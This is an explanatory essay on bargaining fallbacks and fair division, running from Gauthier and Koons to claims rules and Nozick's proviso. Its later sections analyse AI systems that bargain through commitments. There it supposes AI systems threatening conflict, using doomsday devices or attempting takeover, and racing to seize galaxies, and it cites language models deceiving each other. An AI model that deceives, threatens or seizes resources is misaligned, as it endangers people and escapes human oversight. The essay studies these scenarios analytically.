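
A boycott of unfair bargainers also needs a shared standard of fairness. Koons treats choosing this standard as a coordination problem. In his simplest example, two people each adopt one of two standards and refuse to cooperate on any other. If both adopt the first standard, they get 3 and 2 respectively. If both adopt the second, they get 2 and 3. If they choose differently, they both get 0. Both people do better by agreeing on either standard than by choosing differently, but each prefers the standard that favours him.

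People often solve such problems by picking whatever stands out. Koons borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people who forgot to agree on a meeting place in New York might both try Times Square at noon. Precedent can make an option stand out, so a society tends to keep whatever conception of fairness it already has, even if it looks arbitrary to outsiders. Either the no-interaction baseline or a baseline that favours the strong could be such a convention.

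Koons thinks the more natural starting point is what a person would have after withdrawing from the cooperative scheme into a lawless state of nature like the one Thomas Hobbes described. This is close to Viminitz's comparison. The best argument against this baseline is Gauthier's objection to Buchanan, that it encourages predation, which Koons also illustrates with figures. If both parties bargain from a no-coercion baseline, they gain nothing by preying on each other, so they refrain and get 3 each. If they bargain from the lawless baseline, each does better by preying, whatever the other does. When only one preys, he gets 4 and his victim gets 1, and when both prey, they get 2 each. Since 3 is better than 2, both parties should prefer the no-coercion baseline.

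Koons objects that the parties can bargain from an imagined struggle. They would estimate how each would fare with only his natural abilities and vulnerabilities, leaving out any investment in attack or defence. Nobody would then gain by arming, but the naturally stronger party would still get more.

If A's 65 depended on armed patrol boats, for instance, the companies could leave the boats out of the calculation. If they estimated that a struggle without the boats would end at (50, 10), the split would be 70 for A and 30 for B. A would have no reason to buy patrol boats and would still do better than its 60 under the no-interaction baseline. So the waste of an arms race is a reason to ignore weapons when setting a fallback, but not a reason to choose the no-interaction baseline in particular. Koons's alternative has its own practical weakness, since the companies must agree on how a hypothetical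 fight would end, with equipment neither has.

Weaker people can sometimes make a stronger person accept no-coercion terms by joining forces. Koons imagines one strong but unproductive person and two weak but productive ones. If all three cooperate on terms that reflect strength, the strong one gets 3 and the others get 1 each. If they cooperate on no-coercion terms, he gets 2 and they get 3 each. The two weak people can get 2 each by shutting him out, which would leave him with 0, so he has to accept the no-coercion terms.

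In Koons's view, no one can expect a share so large that the others would do better without him. He treats this as a limit on what anyone can claim, not as a defence of Gauthier's baseline. As a society grows, each new member adds less, and this limit comes to matter more than the fallback because each person ends up with roughly what he contributes. Two parties alone on a lake have nobody else to combine with, so the fallback remains just as important for them.

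### A bargain that nobody made

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why Gauthier's bargain should bind anyone. Gauthier tells people to live by terms they would have reached in an imaginary negotiation, rather than terms they actually agreed to, and that negotiation starts from positions they may never have occupied.

It may be rational to keep a commitment that was worth making, but we can imagine circumstances in which all sorts of commitments would be worth making. Carlsmith imagines an eccentric who offers ten million dollars to anyone who will acquire a disposition to tear out some hair whenever he hears the word "Eureka". Accepting could be rational, but someone who never received the offer has no reason to tear out his hair just because he would have accepted. Gauthier therefore needs to explain why his own imaginary negotiation is different. In 2013 he answered that living by its terms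 makes society as much like a voluntary association as possible. Carlsmith finds this ideal attractive but sees no reason for a purely self-interested person to care about it.

Gauthier can argue that, before anyone has made threats, both sides might gain from promising never to make any, because carrying out a threat hurts both. Carlsmith finds this more convincing than Gauthier's claim that threats are idle, but he points out that both parties can make commitments. The weaker party can commit to refusing any split worse for it than the no-interaction one, and the stronger party can commit to refusing any split worse for it than the one its power would win. On the lake, B would insist on at least 40 and A on at least 80. To favour B's commitment, Gauthier needs a reason that A would accept even though it knows it is the stronger company.

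Carlsmith gives a harsher version of the case in which A would get 65 from a fight. Two men, Big and Little, can each create one happy day for himself or give two happy days to the other. Big can also create three happy days for himself by burning Little alive. If they cooperate, each gets two. Big cares only about himself, so he prefers to burn Little and get three. Gauthier's proviso doesn't protect Little, because it applies only to people who intend to cooperate, and Big doesn't.

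Big might have agreed to spare Little if he hadn't known which of the two he would be. But Gauthier lets his bargainers know who they are, because he wants to show that morality is rational for people in their actual positions.

### Cooperation without negotiation

Viminitz's comparison assumes that the parties hold talks that can fail. Treutlein studies cooperation without talks, between agents in parts of the universe so far apart that they can't affect each other. If two of them reason in similar ways, one agent's decision to help the other's cause is evidence that the other will do the same. Both could gain if each gave some weight to the other's goals.

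Each agent still has to decide how much weight to give the other agents' goals, and Treutlein treats this as a bargaining problem, which requires a fallback. But nobody makes an offer or walks away, so "failure to agree" has no clear meaning. One possible fallback is the Nash equilibrium in which every agent pursues only its own goals. Another is the threat point, although bargaining from there can leave a party worse off than in a Nash equilibrium, as in Treutlein's two-player game. He thinks threats should matter even less here than in ordinary bargaining, since nobody can issue one. He doesn't dismiss them entirely, because agents may predict each other's choices by imagining how a negotiation would go.

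Treutlein illustrates a different weakness of the Nash equilibrium with three agents, who get 5, 5 and 15 if each pursues its own goals. The first two can get 8 each by working together on a goal they share, but this leaves the third with only 5. A compromise of 6, 6 and 17 would be better for everyone than the equilibrium, but the first two would abandon it to get their 8. No arrangement can give the third agent its 15 and also keep the first two from leaving.

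The third agent's 15 depends on the other two not cooperating with each other. With more than two parties, a baseline on which each "goes its own way" has to specify whether the others go their own ways too. Treutlein suggests basing each agent's fallback on the least favourable efficient agreement the others might make among themselves, without allowing threats. In his example, this lowers the third agent's fallback from 15 to 5. Nash's rule would then give the three agents 7, 7 and 11, so the first two would still do better without the third.

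### AI systems that choose their own fallback

Gauthier thought threats were idle because people would not carry them out. Advanced AI systems might be able to bind themselves in ways that people can't, and prove to each other that they have done so. This could make their threats more credible, but also their promises to leave the other side alone.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published in June 2026 by Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, models two such systems contesting a resource. Each reports its demands and a policy for its outside option, which is what it will do if the talks fail, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. The systems divide the resource according to their demands if these are compatible; otherwise, each follows its outside-option policy.

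DiGiovanni uses "program" to mean a procedure that determines both the demands and the policy. A program can take the other system's program into account. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove that the other side would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight if they disagree. Before settling on a program, a system can make partial commitments, such as handing the negotiation to a successor. It can also choose whether to learn what the other has committed to. Bargaining begins once each knows the other's program. The model assumes that commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information.

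In this model, the parties choose the non-agreement outcome. Suppose two AI systems face the same payoffs as the fishing companies, and each adopts a program that will leave the other alone after failed talks, provided that the other's program will do the same. Failed talks would then actually lead to (40, 20), the no-interaction baseline, so Viminitz's objection no longer applies.

For both systems to adopt such a policy, each would have to verify how the other would behave in a situation that may never arise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can check afterwards by observing what happened. A promise not to cut nets is one example, since B will notice if A breaks it. But by then B has lost its nets, so B can rely on the promise only as far as a court or the damage to A's reputation would deter A from breaking it. Where no such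 penalty exists, B would have to inspect A's decision-making in advance. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think this requires a high degree of transparency, which seems unattainable when the decisions are made in people's heads. DiGiovanni suggests that interpretability tools, which are used to examine the internal workings of an AI model, might make such transparency possible for AI systems.

Inspecting one program would not be enough if A could build a successor or hire an agent to cut the nets. The promise has to cover everything that acts for A and apply during the talks. The parties also need to agree on what counts as leaving each other alone, or either may discover too late that the other's definition was narrower.

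The condition in each program creates a further difficulty. A's program leaves B alone only if B's program would leave A alone, and B's program has the same condition in reverse. B must therefore know how A's program would respond to programs other than the one B has chosen. The background section of *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes how researchers have approached this problem. In the first designs, a program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own. These designs are brittle because rival developers are unlikely to write identical code. Later designs let a program cooperate based on what it can prove about the other. The paper also cites experiments in which language models that could read each other's programs sometimes cooperated and sometimes deceived each other.

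Even perfect verification would not give A a motive to leave B alone. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) summarizes a family of game-theory results called folk theorems. With suitable commitments, any payoffs that the parties could achieve together can be an equilibrium, as long as each party gets at least as much as it can guarantee itself. In the fishing example, ordinary rivalry gives A 35 and B 5, and neither company can guarantee itself more. Splits of 60–40 and 80–20 are therefore both possible equilibria. If A could guarantee itself 65, the 60–40 split would no longer be one. Credible commitment makes the no-interaction split possible when A has no such guarantee, but the parties still face Koons's problem of choosing among standards.

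The parties' demands may also be incompatible. If A commits to demanding 80 and B to demanding 40, the total of 120 is more than is available, and each follows its outside-option policy. Even advanced systems that could look at each other's programs before committing might choose not to, as DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo "equilibrium"*. If B looks at A's program first, B probably intends to adjust its demands to what it finds. A can foresee this, so it has a reason to demand more from anyone who looks. B may then prefer to commit without looking and risk a conflict. A similar problem arises if B's program lowers its demands whenever they clash with A's, because A then gains by demanding more.

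The systems could still coordinate if they reasoned so similarly that each could treat its own choice as a guide to the other's. DiGiovanni doubts they would, because even two systems with the same theory of rational choice might describe the problem differently or notice different evidence about each other. He therefore doesn't assume that AI systems will reach an equilibrium.

Clashing demands need not lead to all-out conflict. A commenter on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* proposed a milder commitment for two parties who each want 51% of a resource. Each destroys enough of the other's share to reduce it to 49%, then a further half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. The process settles with 47% for each, so together they lose 6% of the resource.

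### Making conflict cheaper without agreeing on what is fair

Researchers have proposed a remedy, called a safe Pareto improvement, that doesn't require the parties to agree on a fallback. It is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off and at least one better off, however they would have bargained otherwise. In its 2026 research agenda on these improvements, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes the basic idea as reducing the harm from conflict while bargaining as if the harm were the same.

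The agenda includes an example of two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor that they will build together. One demands that half of the successor's values be its own. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get them. These demands are incompatible, so the device goes off. Both could instead add a clause to their programs that applies only if the other's program has a similar clause. Their demands stay the same, but if the talks fail, each tries to take over without using a doomsday device. They still haven't settled whether 50% or 80% is fair, and they may still fight, but both prefer this to the device going off.

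The fishing companies could do the same. If A demands 80 and B demands 40, the nets get cut, and A ends up with 20 and B with −40. If a clause replaced net-cutting with ordinary rivalry, A would get 35 and B would get 5, a gain of 15 for A and 45 for B.

However, A has to worry about how the clause will affect B's demands. Without it, B should refuse to give in only if the chance that A will carry out its threat is below a quarter. With it, failure leaves B with 5 instead of −40, so B does better by refusing as long as that chance is below four-sevenths. B would hold out more often, and A might regret having made conflict less harmful to B.

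The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that could reassure A. Under participation independence, a party makes the same demands as it would if the other had not joined the scheme. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other would not join. A party that demands 60% whether or not the other joins satisfies participation independence. But if it would have demanded only 50% had it known beforehand that the other would stay out, it violates foreknowledge independence, because the prospect of less harmful conflict has raised its demands. The agenda leaves open whether parties need foreknowledge independence, the stricter condition. Both conditions are hard to check because, like a no-interaction policy, they depend on how a program would have behaved in other circumstances.

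A surrogate goal might avoid some of this checking. Suppose B hands its negotiations to an AI system that it has designed to mind a painted buoy slightly more than cut nets. A can now threaten to paint a buoy. B's system gives in as often as it would have to save its nets, so A loses no bargaining power. If A carries out the threat, B still has its nets and A keeps the fishing it would have lost by cutting them. A will go along with this only if it believes that B's system really cares about the buoy.

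The timing also matters, because if B sets its demands before adopting the surrogate goal, it chooses them knowing that no threat will really hurt it. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk also worry that developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident, for instance by forbidding an AI system to change its goals without human approval, even when no human is available to ask.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on the game of Chicken, in which each of two players can dare or swerve. A player who dares wins if the other swerves, but if both dare, they crash. They could agree to toss a coin to decide who wins, which would be worth 3 to each on average. But if each expects to win 5 by daring, neither sees the coin toss as an improvement, and each has a reason to claim it expects to win even if it doesn't. Viminitz's comparison faces the same difficulty, since the parties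 may disagree about what would happen without a deal.

The players get around the disagreement by making their moves on paper, in what Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a token game. They commit beforehand to the real actions and payments that will follow each result on paper. In this version of Chicken, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose this, because swerving always gives it more, but conceding produces a larger total than any other result. If the first player dares on paper and the second swerves, the second concedes in reality and the first pays it 3. If both dare on paper, they hold a lottery between a real crash and both swerving.

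| Moves | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the new game is half the old one plus 2.5. Since utility scales are arbitrary, this change doesn't affect which moves are worth making. The players should therefore play the token game as they would have played the original, and neither is worse off, whatever they would have done. The argument depends on the players reasoning this way, but real players might well become bolder because a crash now gives them −2 instead of −9.

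Opportunities of this kind may be common. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player and found that allowing payments made improvements considerably larger and more frequent than under earlier methods. If the players can also sell an outsider a claim on whatever they would save by avoiding bad results, an improvement exists in almost every game where their interests are not completely opposed.

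One player can get all the gains. In a variant of Chicken without the option to concede, where the first player gets 6 for winning and the second still gets 5, the best token game with payments improves only the first player's results. When several improvements are available, the players have to choose among them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld treat this choice as a bargaining problem in which the fallback is to play the original game. They find that payments tend to make the problem harder, because the players can use them to shift gains between themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk points to a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues, who found conditions under which each party would choose to join an improvement that leaves nobody worse off than if they had given in completely. Those conditions include assumptions about how parties who stay out of the scheme will behave, which the Center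 regards as unsettled.

A stronger party has much less reason to reject a safe Pareto improvement than a no-interaction baseline, because it keeps its advantage. If A would get 65 from a struggle, an acceptable scheme must leave it with at least 65. If A would get 80 by threatening B, it can still demand 80. The safe Pareto improvement protects B from the worst results of failed talks, but it doesn't give B better terms when talks succeed.

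Caspar Oesterheld has pointed out a related gap in the case for these schemes. The schemes improve on how the parties would otherwise have bargained, but that doesn't explain why the parties should choose only between that way of bargaining and its improved version. B might do better with a different policy, such as never giving in to threats.

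## When each party alone could have the whole resource

The fishing companies' no-interaction baseline was (40, 20) because each company had its own shore. Suppose instead that the lake has a single fishing ground worth 100 a year, and that either company could catch all the fish by itself. Each company would earn 100 if the other did not exist, so the no-interaction baseline is (100, 100), although the lake yields only 100 in total. The same difficulty arises with any resource that either party could use up alone, such as a village pasture or a cluster of galaxies.

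### A fallback outside the feasible set

In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff lists two of Nash's assumptions that fail here. The fallback must be in the feasible set, and at least one feasible deal must be better for both parties than the fallback. On this lake, no deal gives either company more than 100, and if one gets 100 the other gets nothing. The surplus, S − d1 − d2, is 100 − 200 = −100, so the companies have a loss to share.

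Nash's solution is therefore undefined, and applying his product rule anyway would absurdly have the companies leave all the fish in the lake. The product is (x1 − 100)(x2 − 100). Both factors are negative whenever the companies share the catch, so the product is positive and grows as the companies get less. It is 2,500 if each gets 50 and 10,000 if they catch nothing. Gauthier's rule also fails, since each company could claim only 100 − 100 = 0.

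The formula for parties who can make side payments still produces a plausible split of 50 each, but the usual reason for accepting it no longer applies. Neither company can get its fallback of 100 by refusing to deal, because the other will still be on the lake.

The baseline is infeasible whenever the two stand-alone payoffs add up to more than the parties can produce together. Suppose that joint total is 100. If A could earn 60 alone and B could earn 30, the baseline would be feasible and would leave a surplus of 10. If they could earn 70 and 40, it would be infeasible because the payoffs would add up to 110.

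### Stand-alone payoffs as limits

A stand-alone payoff can limit what a party may fairly receive, even if it cannot serve as a fallback. The economist Hervé Moulin has studied such limits in papers from *Uniform externalities* (1990) to *Dividing a Commons under Tight Guarantees* (2024, with Anna Bogomolnaia).

When users interfere with each other, the stand-alone payoff is an upper limit. If A received more than it could have earned alone, it would profit from B's presence even though sharing the lake leaves less for each of them, and B would bear more than the whole loss.

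When users help each other, the stand-alone payoff is a lower limit on what each should get. Suppose one airline needs a runway that costs 10 and another needs a shorter one that costs 6. The longer runway can serve both, so sharing saves them 6, and neither should pay more than it would alone.

Atay and Trudeau (2024), in *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games*, derive such limits by letting the parties take turns. A party that chooses first acts as if the other were inactive, and a party that chooses last takes what remains. Each party does what is best for itself, so threats play no part. When each party's use hinders the other's, choosing first gives a party its upper limit and choosing last its lower limit.

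If either company could catch everything, the limits are 0 and 100 for both, so they don't rule out any division. The limits are slightly tighter if B could earn only 60 alone. A takes 100 if it goes first and 40 if B does, so A's share should lie between 40 and 100, and B's between 0 and 60. Atay and Trudeau compare this to a run on a bank, where early customers withdraw everything they are owed and late ones get what is left.

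International river law sets tighter limits. One doctrine lets a country use any water that flows through its territory, which gives an upper limit. Another gives it absolute rights over the water that enters the river on its own territory, which gives a lower limit. Suppose the upstream country could earn 40 from its own water. The downstream country could earn 20 from its own water, or 50 if it had the whole river, and together they could earn 70. The upstream country's limits are both 40, so it gets 40 and the downstream country gets the remaining 30. This division depends mainly on the lower limits, which depend on borders. The companies have no borders on the lake, so neither has a guaranteed minimum.

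### Three ways to share the loss

Creditors of a bankrupt firm are in a similar position, because the firm owes them more than it has. Economists call this a claims problem, and *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) surveys the literature. *Bargaining problems with claims* (Chun and Thomson, 1992) brought claims into bargaining theory. Each bargaining problem in that paper has two reference points, a fallback that the parties can reach and a pair of claims that cannot both be met in full. Treating the stand-alone payoffs as claims removes the contradiction, because a party can give up part of a claim.

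If both companies claim 100, any rule that treats equals equally gives them 50 each. The choice of rule matters when the claims differ. Suppose A could earn 100 alone and B could earn 60 alone, but neither would get anything without a deal. The claims exceed the catch by 60.

| Rule | A's share | B's share | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Proportional shares | 62.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 22.5 |
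| Equal losses | 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Equal awards divides the catch as evenly as possible without giving anyone more than it claims. It assumes that the companies have equal rights to the lake, however much each could get from it. A would object that it gives up 50 while B gives up only 10. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) connects this rule with the principle of equality before the law in the Mishneh Torah, a medieval code of Jewish law.

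They trace the proportional rule to Aristotle, who thought that unequal people should receive shares in proportion to their relevant differences. Under it, each company gets 62.5% of its claim. The rule treats A's ability to earn more alone as a relevant difference, which B would dispute.

The equal-losses rule takes the same amount from each company, on the assumption that a unit lost matters as much to one as to the other. B would object that it loses half its claim while A loses less than a third. B's complaint would be stronger in a bad year. If the catch fell to 30, the claims would exceed it by 130, and half of that is more than B's whole claim, so B would get nothing and A would get all 30.

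The companies' incentives to misstate their positions also depend on the rule. If B could convince others that its stand-alone payoff was 80, its share would rise from 30 to 40 under equal losses and from 37.5 to about 44 under the proportional rule, but stay at 50 under equal awards. But A could gain under equal awards by splitting into two companies that claim 50 each. Each of the three claimants would then get a third of the catch, so A's two companies would get about 67 in total. Splitting would not change A's total under the proportional rule, and would lower it from 70 to 60 under equal losses.

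Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose a compromise that gives each party a fixed minimum, or its whole claim if that is smaller, and divides the rest in proportion to what remains of each claim. Someone still has to choose the minimum. If it were 25, A would get about 59 and B about 41.

Claims don't remove the need for a fallback either. Chun and Thomson's proportional solution lies on the straight line from the fallback to the claims. If failed talks would leave the companies with (35, 5), as in their ordinary rivalry, the solution gives A 67.5 and B 32.5. A gains 5 from its strength in the rivalry, which the no-interaction baseline was meant to exclude. *Efficient solutions for bargaining problems with claims* (1994) points out that when the parties cannot make side payments, neither this solution nor the main alternative, based on equal losses, always uses up all the gains from cooperation.

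### Why one party would earn less alone

The fairest rule may depend on why B would earn only 60. B might have too few boats to catch more, or it might have enough boats but sell its fish for 60% of A's price.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin separate these cases by asking what each party would get if the other were exactly like it. They treat the answer as the least a party should receive when users get in each other's way as in these examples.

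If B has too few boats to catch all the fish alone, two companies like B could still catch them all together and would get 50 each. Two companies like A would also get 50 each. Only the equal awards rule gives both A and B this minimum of 50. Bogomolnaia and Moulin object that, in problems of this type, the proportional rule makes the smaller users bear low returns that they are not responsible for.

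If B has trouble selling its fish, two companies like B would earn 60 in all, or 30 each. The minimums are now 50 for A and 30 for B, which leaves 20 to divide. All three rules pass the test, with equal awards and equal losses at opposite ends of the permitted range. The best plan is for A to catch all the fish and pay B its share in money.

In *Bargaining with transfers*, Curello and Jindani (2025) derive a rule for such payments whose simplest form agrees with equal losses. Each party gets an equal share of the best total, adjusted by the difference between its claim and the average claim. The average claim here is 80, so A gets 50 + 20 = 70 and B gets 50 − 20 = 30.

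Their rule can also discount claims that rest on wasteful arrangements. If B has too few boats, the discount changes nothing, because B can catch 60 while A catches the other 40, and the total is still 100. If B sells its fish badly, its claim rests on an arrangement in which the lake earns only 60. A discount that adds the total earnings under each arrangement to the party's own payoff would raise A's claim to 200 and B's to 120. B's share would then fall to 10, well below the 30 it would get by sharing the lake with a company like itself. Discounting makes sense if a claim is a bargaining position, since A can point out that B's best alternative wastes money, but it is harder to defend if both companies have an equal right to use the lake.

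### Measuring sacrifices instead of gains

The equal-losses solution compares what each party gives up from its ideal outcome, whereas the Nash solution compares what each gains over its fallback. Nalebuff heard both kinds of argument when negotiating with a company 2,000 times the size of his own. Together, the companies could save $5 million by buying ingredients at the larger company's prices. The larger company asked for $4 million of the savings because money mattered less to it, so it needed more to gain as much. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the larger company, it could easily give up the $4 million.

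He gives a smaller example in which Abe and Bea divide a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it and Abe wants two-thirds. Nash's rule gives them half each. If they instead apply Nash's conditions to what each gives up from their ideal share, Abe gets a third and Bea gets two-thirds.

These are the equal-awards and equal-losses divisions for claims of two-thirds and one. The proportional division, two-fifths for Abe and three-fifths for Bea, also corresponds to a standard bargaining rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its greatest possible gain. Nalebuff shows that this rule gives the same answer whether people count gains or sacrifices. This supports proportional shares but isn't decisive, because he finds another rule with the same property.

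Experiments have not settled which view people take. Nalebuff cites a 1974 study by Nydegger and Owen in which people dividing tokens of unequal value came closer to equal sacrifices. In data from a 1979 study by Roth and Malouf, eight of nine negotiations ended at or near equal gains.

Nalebuff's version of equal sacrifice offers little support for using stand-alone payoffs as ideals. He measures sacrifices only from outcomes that the other party might accept, because an ideal that the other party would reject makes the sacrifice look artificially large. Suppose the catch is worth 100 and failed talks would leave A with 35 and B with 5. Counting side payments, A can then hope for at most 95 and B for at most 65. These add up to 60 more than the catch, so each gives up 30, and they end up with 65 and 35. Sharing the gains over (35, 5) equally gives the same split.

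The calculation now depends on ordinary rivalry instead of the stand-alone payoffs. Anyone who wants to keep rivalry out of the fallback must therefore reject Nalebuff's restriction and say that a party can give up something it had no prospect of getting, because it would have had that thing if the other party had never existed.

### What Gauthier's proviso permits on the lake

Gauthier's proviso against bettering oneself at another's expense does not help choose among these divisions. He compares how each party fares with how it would have fared in the other's absence, and when either company could earn 100 alone, neither can end up with more than 100. Even if A takes every fish and B gets nothing, A is only as well off as it would have been without B.

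His exception for avoiding a loss leads to the same result. If B complains that A's fishing worsens its position, A can answer that every fish it leaves for B puts it further below the 100 it would have had alone. B can give the same answer if A complains. The proportionality requirement that Hubin and Lambeth wanted to add would not help, since B loses no more from each fish A takes than A would lose by leaving it.

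The proviso still requires A to keep B's loss as small as possible, so A may not burn B's boats if fishing faster would be enough. If B could earn only 60 alone, the proviso also stops B from taking more than 60 at A's expense. It then permits every division from (40, 60) to (100, 0), the same range that Atay and Trudeau's method gives. But Gauthier needed a definite starting point for the bargaining, and the proviso doesn't provide one here.

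A small change in the wording reverses the verdict. Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, also imagines that the person taking a resource never existed, but asks only whether the taking leaves anyone else worse off. If A claims the lake as its property, B loses what it could have caught without A, so A's claim fails, and B's claim fails for the same reason.

Spafford concludes that almost nobody can come to own natural resources. He considers the reply that an owner may benefit others, for example by preventing overfishing in a pond. Most people might then be better off buying fish from the owner for years than eating for free for a few weeks. But if even one person wants fish only for those few weeks, the owner has made that person worse off, and the claim to own the pond fails. So of two provisos that both start from the other party's absence, one can permit either company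 to take the whole lake while the other forbids both to own any of it.

### Cohen's objection to Nozick's baseline

Nozick's proviso avoids this deadlock by requiring that nobody be worse off than they would be if the resource had stayed unowned and open to everyone. Suppose open fishing again leaves A with 35 and B with 5. If A takes the lake and pays B 10 to stay away, A keeps 90, and the proviso is satisfied because B is better off than under open fishing.

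In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), G. A. Cohen objects that an unowned lake is only one possible comparison. If B had taken the lake first, it could have paid A 40 and kept 60. If the companies had owned it jointly, neither could have fished without the other's consent. Both would have got nothing without a deal, and an even split of the gains would have given them 50 each. B's 10 looks generous compared with 5 but poor compared with 50 or 60. Nozick therefore has to explain why the lake starts out unowned, and his proviso cannot explain this because it already assumes that the lake is unowned.

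Cohen discusses joint ownership using an example with two people, Able and Infirm, of whom only Able can produce anything. He argues that they would share equally any surplus beyond what they need to live, because Infirm's consent is as necessary as Able's work. Tom Palmer, a libertarian critic, replies that Able could refuse to produce the surplus unless he received more of it. Able could make this threat, but Infirm could respond by withholding consent.

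Cohen admits that joint ownership has a serious drawback, because people who need permission for everything they do have little use for the right to control their own bodies. He thinks this right is also of little use to a worker who must accept a job from the only owner or starve.

*Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition* (Libertarian Papers) defends a reply by Narveson that uses no proviso. On this view, ownership is a set of rights to act without interference. Nobody is doing anything with an untouched lake, so nobody owns it. The first person to use it interferes with no one, but a later arrival who pushes in interferes with the first. The article compares this to a cinema, where the first person to reach a seat may keep it.

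Cohen answers that protecting an activity does not require giving anyone ownership of the place where it happens. A swimmer needs others to leave him alone while he swims, but he doesn't need to own the pond. Similarly, A could have a right to go on fishing without a right to all the fish that remain.

The libertarian reply is weakest in the case of two companies on a lake. It sets aside cases where two people arrive at the same time, suggesting that they could negotiate and own the place jointly. But negotiation needs a fallback, and the companies have none. The article also concedes that it has no comfortable answer when someone takes the only pond in a desert with two inhabitants, though it describes such cases as unlikely in real life. Its main argument against joint ownership is that each additional person adds another veto, while under private ownership each additional person may offer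 another job or trade. With only two parties, each faces just one veto and has nobody else to trade with.

Libertarians need not insist on first use, however. A comment on Mises Wire, a libertarian site, notes that Hillel Steiner has built a libertarian system on an equal initial division of natural resources, after which people may trade as they like. If the companies divided the lake in half and B sold its fish at 60% of A's price, A could earn 50 and B could earn 30, which is a feasible fallback. A could then rent B's half, raising their total from 80 to 100. Splitting the gain evenly would give A 60 and B 40. If B's only disadvantage were a smaller fleet, it could still catch fish worth 50 in its half, so there would be no gain to bargain over.

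## Two AI systems and one reachable universe

Two AI systems that could each settle every galaxy within reach are in the same position as two companies that could each catch every fish in the lake. Their stand-alone payoffs add up to about twice what there is to share. Nobody appears to have published a no-interaction baseline for such a pair, so any figures for their shares have to be derived by combining estimates of what a civilization could reach with the rules for dividing a resource when the claims add up to more than the resource.

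The closest published model concerns people and AI. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) compares what each side gets under a deal to what it would have without the other. If the AI needs nothing from people and doesn't care about them, any resource it leaves to them is a loss to it. No division then makes both sides better off than they would be alone, and the same is true of two AI systems that want the same galaxies.

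### What one system could reach alone

Distant galaxies are moving away from us ever faster because the expansion of space is accelerating. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that nothing leaving Earth now, not even light, can reach a galaxy more than 16.5 billion light years away today. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, fewer than 5% of those in the observable universe. The limit moves inward by about one light year each year, which puts three more galaxies and roughly one part in five billion of the volume out of reach. A delay of a million years would put about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%.

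Real spacecraft would be slower than light. A craft that maintained half the speed of light would get half as far, so it could reach only an eighth of the volume. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) consider probes that get a single push at launch and then lose speed as space expands. Counting only bright galaxies, they estimate that such probes could reach 116 million galaxies if launched at 50% of the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 4.13 billion at 99%.

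Launching the probes would take little energy or time by astronomical standards. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a 30-gram probe that could build copies of itself from local materials. They estimate that sending such probes to every galaxy in range would take at most about six hours of the Sun's output. A swarm of mirrors made from Mercury would collect the energy. Starting with one square kilometre of solar panels, automated factories could take Mercury apart in 31 years, because each batch of mirrors would power further mining. If the probes weighed 500 tons each, the launches could take as long as 11,400 years, but even that delay would shrink the reachable volume by only about 0.0002%.

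### A head start of one year

Suppose system A can launch now and system B will be ready in a year. Alone, A would reach 20 billion galaxies and B would reach three fewer. If 20 billion galaxies counts as 100, B's stand-alone payoff is 99.99999998. Equal awards, proportional shares and equal losses all give each system almost exactly half. Equal losses is the best of these rules for A because it preserves the whole difference between the claims, so A gets three galaxies more than B.

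Starting with inferior technology would matter little more than starting late. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the speed of the spacecraft by even one part in five billion. If B had no rival and its first probes could reach only half the speed of light, it would do better to improve them before launching. It could spend a million years doing so and lose only 0.02% of what it could otherwise have reached. The two stand-alone payoffs are therefore nearly equal, however unequal the systems are today, provided that both would survive and eventually master the same technology.

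If both systems are present, their probes are equally fast, and whoever settles a galaxy first can hold it, A's one-year head start lets it reach every galaxy first, and failed talks leave B with nothing. B could reverse this with slightly faster probes. If A's probes travel at 99% of the speed of light and B's at 99.01%, B's catch up after about 10,000 light years, long before either system reaches another large galaxy.

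*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, describes how rivals in such a race might burn up resources to push more and more probes closer to the speed of light, and how the winners might be those who cared only about acquiring and consuming more. Forethought is unsure how much the rivals would waste, because harvesting most of a star's energy quickly may not be feasible. The race could also start within the solar system. *How to make the future better* argues that a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority by grabbing unowned resources there.

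A no-interaction baseline would remove most of the reason to race for a better deal, since a year's lead would be worth only three galaxies under it. The systems would still have a reason to race if they expected the talks to fail.

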